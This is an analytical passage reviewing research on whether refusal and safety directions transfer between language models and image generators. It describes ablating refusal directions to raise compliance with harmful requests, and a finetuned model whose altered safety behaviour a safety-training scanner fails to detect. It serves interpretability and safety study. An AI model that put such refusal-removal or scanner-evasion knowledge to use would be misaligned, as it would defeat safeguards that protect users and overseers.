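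However, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance. The cases also aren't independent, since each model appears in eight of them. The maps, which came from neutral text, explained 48 to 70% of the variance in new neutral text but 13 to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. This poorer fit could account for some of the lost steering effect.

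Even within a single model, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction for truthfulness changed the answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference-in-means direction did when the two were matched for side effects.

The study didn't test refusal, and the models are too close in size to show an effect of scale.

### From language models to image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred safety directions from language models to image generators. They estimated a direction in each language model from 1,000 pairs of descriptions of nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. They then used 27,000 harmless texts to fit maps from the language models to the generators. Some maps were ordinary linear ones, while others could only rotate the space.

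The next table shows how often two automatic detectors flagged an image as unsafe. The carried directions come from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Generator | No steering | Its own direction | Random direction | Carried, linear map | Carried, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 28.1% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 29.9% | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 22.2% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
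| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

With the linear map, the carried directions worked nearly as well as directions estimated from unsafe prompts in the generator itself. The results are convincing for the two Flux models, where random directions did little. In the other two generators, a random direction removed a large share of the unsafe images, so some of the apparent safety comes from disturbing the generator. The rotation's 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo also came with much worse images, whose measured distance from real images rose from 31.7 to 73.5.

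The transfer is less surprising than it sounds, because Poppi and colleagues steered the part of each generator that processes the prompt, and in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo that part is itself a Qwen language model. The direction moves the description of a bloody scene toward that of a calm one, so its success shows that the models separate safe from unsafe content in similar ways. Since the generators don't refuse anything, it can't show that the models share a mechanism for refusing.

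### Matching neurons, heads and features one by one

A linear map can convert a neuron's output vector into another model's space, but the result usually won't match any single neuron there. To find a neuron's counterpart, researchers have to search all the candidates. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, that means comparing about 725 billion pairs of neurons, and a one-to-one matching would leave at least 73% of the larger model's neurons without a partner.

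There are fewer attention heads to match, but their positions don't reliably show which heads correspond across models. Even in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, the heads important for refusal are at different depths. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied a simpler case, heads that attend to the previous token. The study used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters that started from different random weights. These heads developed at similar points in training across models, but their positions were less consistent. Heads could therefore be matched by when they develop or what they do, even if they are in different layers.

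How much a single attention head matters may also depend on the model's design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the most influential head could flip 43 to 63% of a model's decisions in older designs, where every head has its own keys and values, but only 20% in designs where heads share them. Much of what researchers know about individual heads comes from the older designs.

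SAE features seemed more promising for matching because people can often interpret them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in another whose activity correlated best with it on the same tokens. This requires models with the same tokenizer. They compared Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and two generations of Gemma with 2 billion parameters.

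Several features in one model often had the same best match in the other. Lan and colleagues removed these matches from the main results, along with pairs that mostly responded to punctuation or spaces. For nearly all pairs of layers after the first, the remaining features were arranged more similarly in the two models than randomly paired features were. Features for a particular subject, such as emotions, were more similar still. The researchers conclude that parts of the feature spaces correspond, but not the whole spaces. Because of the filtering, even this conclusion applies only to the features that matched well, and none of the tests concerned safety.

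Bello and colleagues later compared whole dictionaries from Gemma 2 2B and 9B and concluded that a linear map approximately relates them, but their results don't support this. They paired features by their position in each dictionary, although separately trained SAEs list their features in arbitrary order. The fit left an error of about 114, or about 13,000 when squared. If every feature's direction has length 1, as is usual in SAEs, the squared lengths sum to 16,384, so the map explained about 21% of the total. With 3,584 adjustable numbers for 16,384 features, a fit to randomly paired features would explain about 22%. Random matrices gave larger errors in the paper, but they may just have contained larger numbers.

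The persona features in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen are a more promising case for safety, since researchers found features with similar meanings in very different models. But they searched each model separately and didn't carry any particular feature from GPT-4o into Llama, so the method transferred, and perhaps the structure did too.

### A scanner with shared thresholds

A tool can also work across families without transferring anything between them, if it measures something comparable in every model. Google's Activation-based Model Scanner, described in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), checks whether someone has removed or altered a model's safety training. It measures how many standard deviations separate harmful and harmless content in activation space, so its scores are comparable between models whose activations differ greatly in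 magnitude.

The scanner correctly classified 10 of 14 model configurations from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families when its developers set the thresholds without using the model under test. With so few configurations, this result is consistent with an accuracy anywhere from about 45 to 88%. The measurements were also noisy. Their 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, while the reported scores for different models ranged from 0.5 to about 5.5.

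Models with less separation tended to comply with more harmful requests, but the correlation was modest, at −0.55, and weaker when the developers used only the models' ranks. One finetuned model showed why the correlation wasn't stronger. It complied with 97% of harmful requests, even though its separation was 5.45 standard deviations and its refusal direction was intact. It still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer acted on the difference, and the scanner couldn't detect that change.

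### A shared mechanism or a shared distinction

The finetuned model raises the same doubt about directions transferred between models. Any capable language model probably distinguishes a request for a bomb from a request for a cake, because the difference helps it predict text. If a map between two models aligns this distinction, a direction from one may trigger refusal in the other even if they learned to refuse in different ways.

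A map between two models is more likely to rebuild the target model's own refusal direction if its training data include harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations are (5, 1) and (2, 1) in the source model, and (1, 7) and (1, 3) in the target. A map that fits both pairs sends the source's difference, (3, 0), to (0, 4), which is the target's own difference. The carried direction would therefore work because the map has rebuilt the target's direction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one could build a refusal direction in the target from the same prompts, but still regard the transfer as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond.

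Armstrong and colleagues' own data give a reason for doubt. They left Mistral-7B out as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests, but the number of pairs shows that they kept it as a source. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts in the map, 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the target's own effect. Mistral was the source in 50 of those runs, so most of the 50 must have reached 80%. A direction from a model that rarely refuses harmful requests can therefore produce refusals in models that usually refuse them.

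Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, transferred a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. They restricted the map between the two models to rotations to try to rule out the map rebuilding the direction. Removing the transferred direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction raised it to 41.5%, and removing a random direction resulted in 9.0%.

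A rotation is a stricter test, but it can still turn any single direction into any other. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is the largest one in both models, the best rotation will align those differences regardless of how each model uses them. Stronger evidence comes from a test that left the hardest category of prompts out of the fit. The transferred probe then scored an AUROC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. This supports the view that the models share a distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that extends to new kinds of harm.

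The 54% recovery with ordinary questions is stronger evidence of correspondence than the 102%, because the researchers built that map without harmful prompts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, fitting a rotation on some concepts and testing whether it can steer models with others. Passing such a test shows that two models arrange concepts alike, but they could still use different heads and neurons to turn a concept into a refusal.

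There is some evidence that models differ more in that later step. *Convergence Without Understanding* measured how similar different models' activations were before and after the point where they settle on an answer. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. According to the paper, findings about how models process their input should transfer better than findings about how they reason toward an answer. If refusal follows this pattern, researchers could carry a detector of harmful requests from a small model to a large one, but would have to search the large model separately for the parts that produce the refusal.

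Developers may need only the shared distinction for detection. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a direction carried over from another model with one estimated from scratch, using the same small number of labeled prompts in the target model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the carried-over direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from a category not used to estimate either direction, compared with 62.8% for the direction estimated from scratch.
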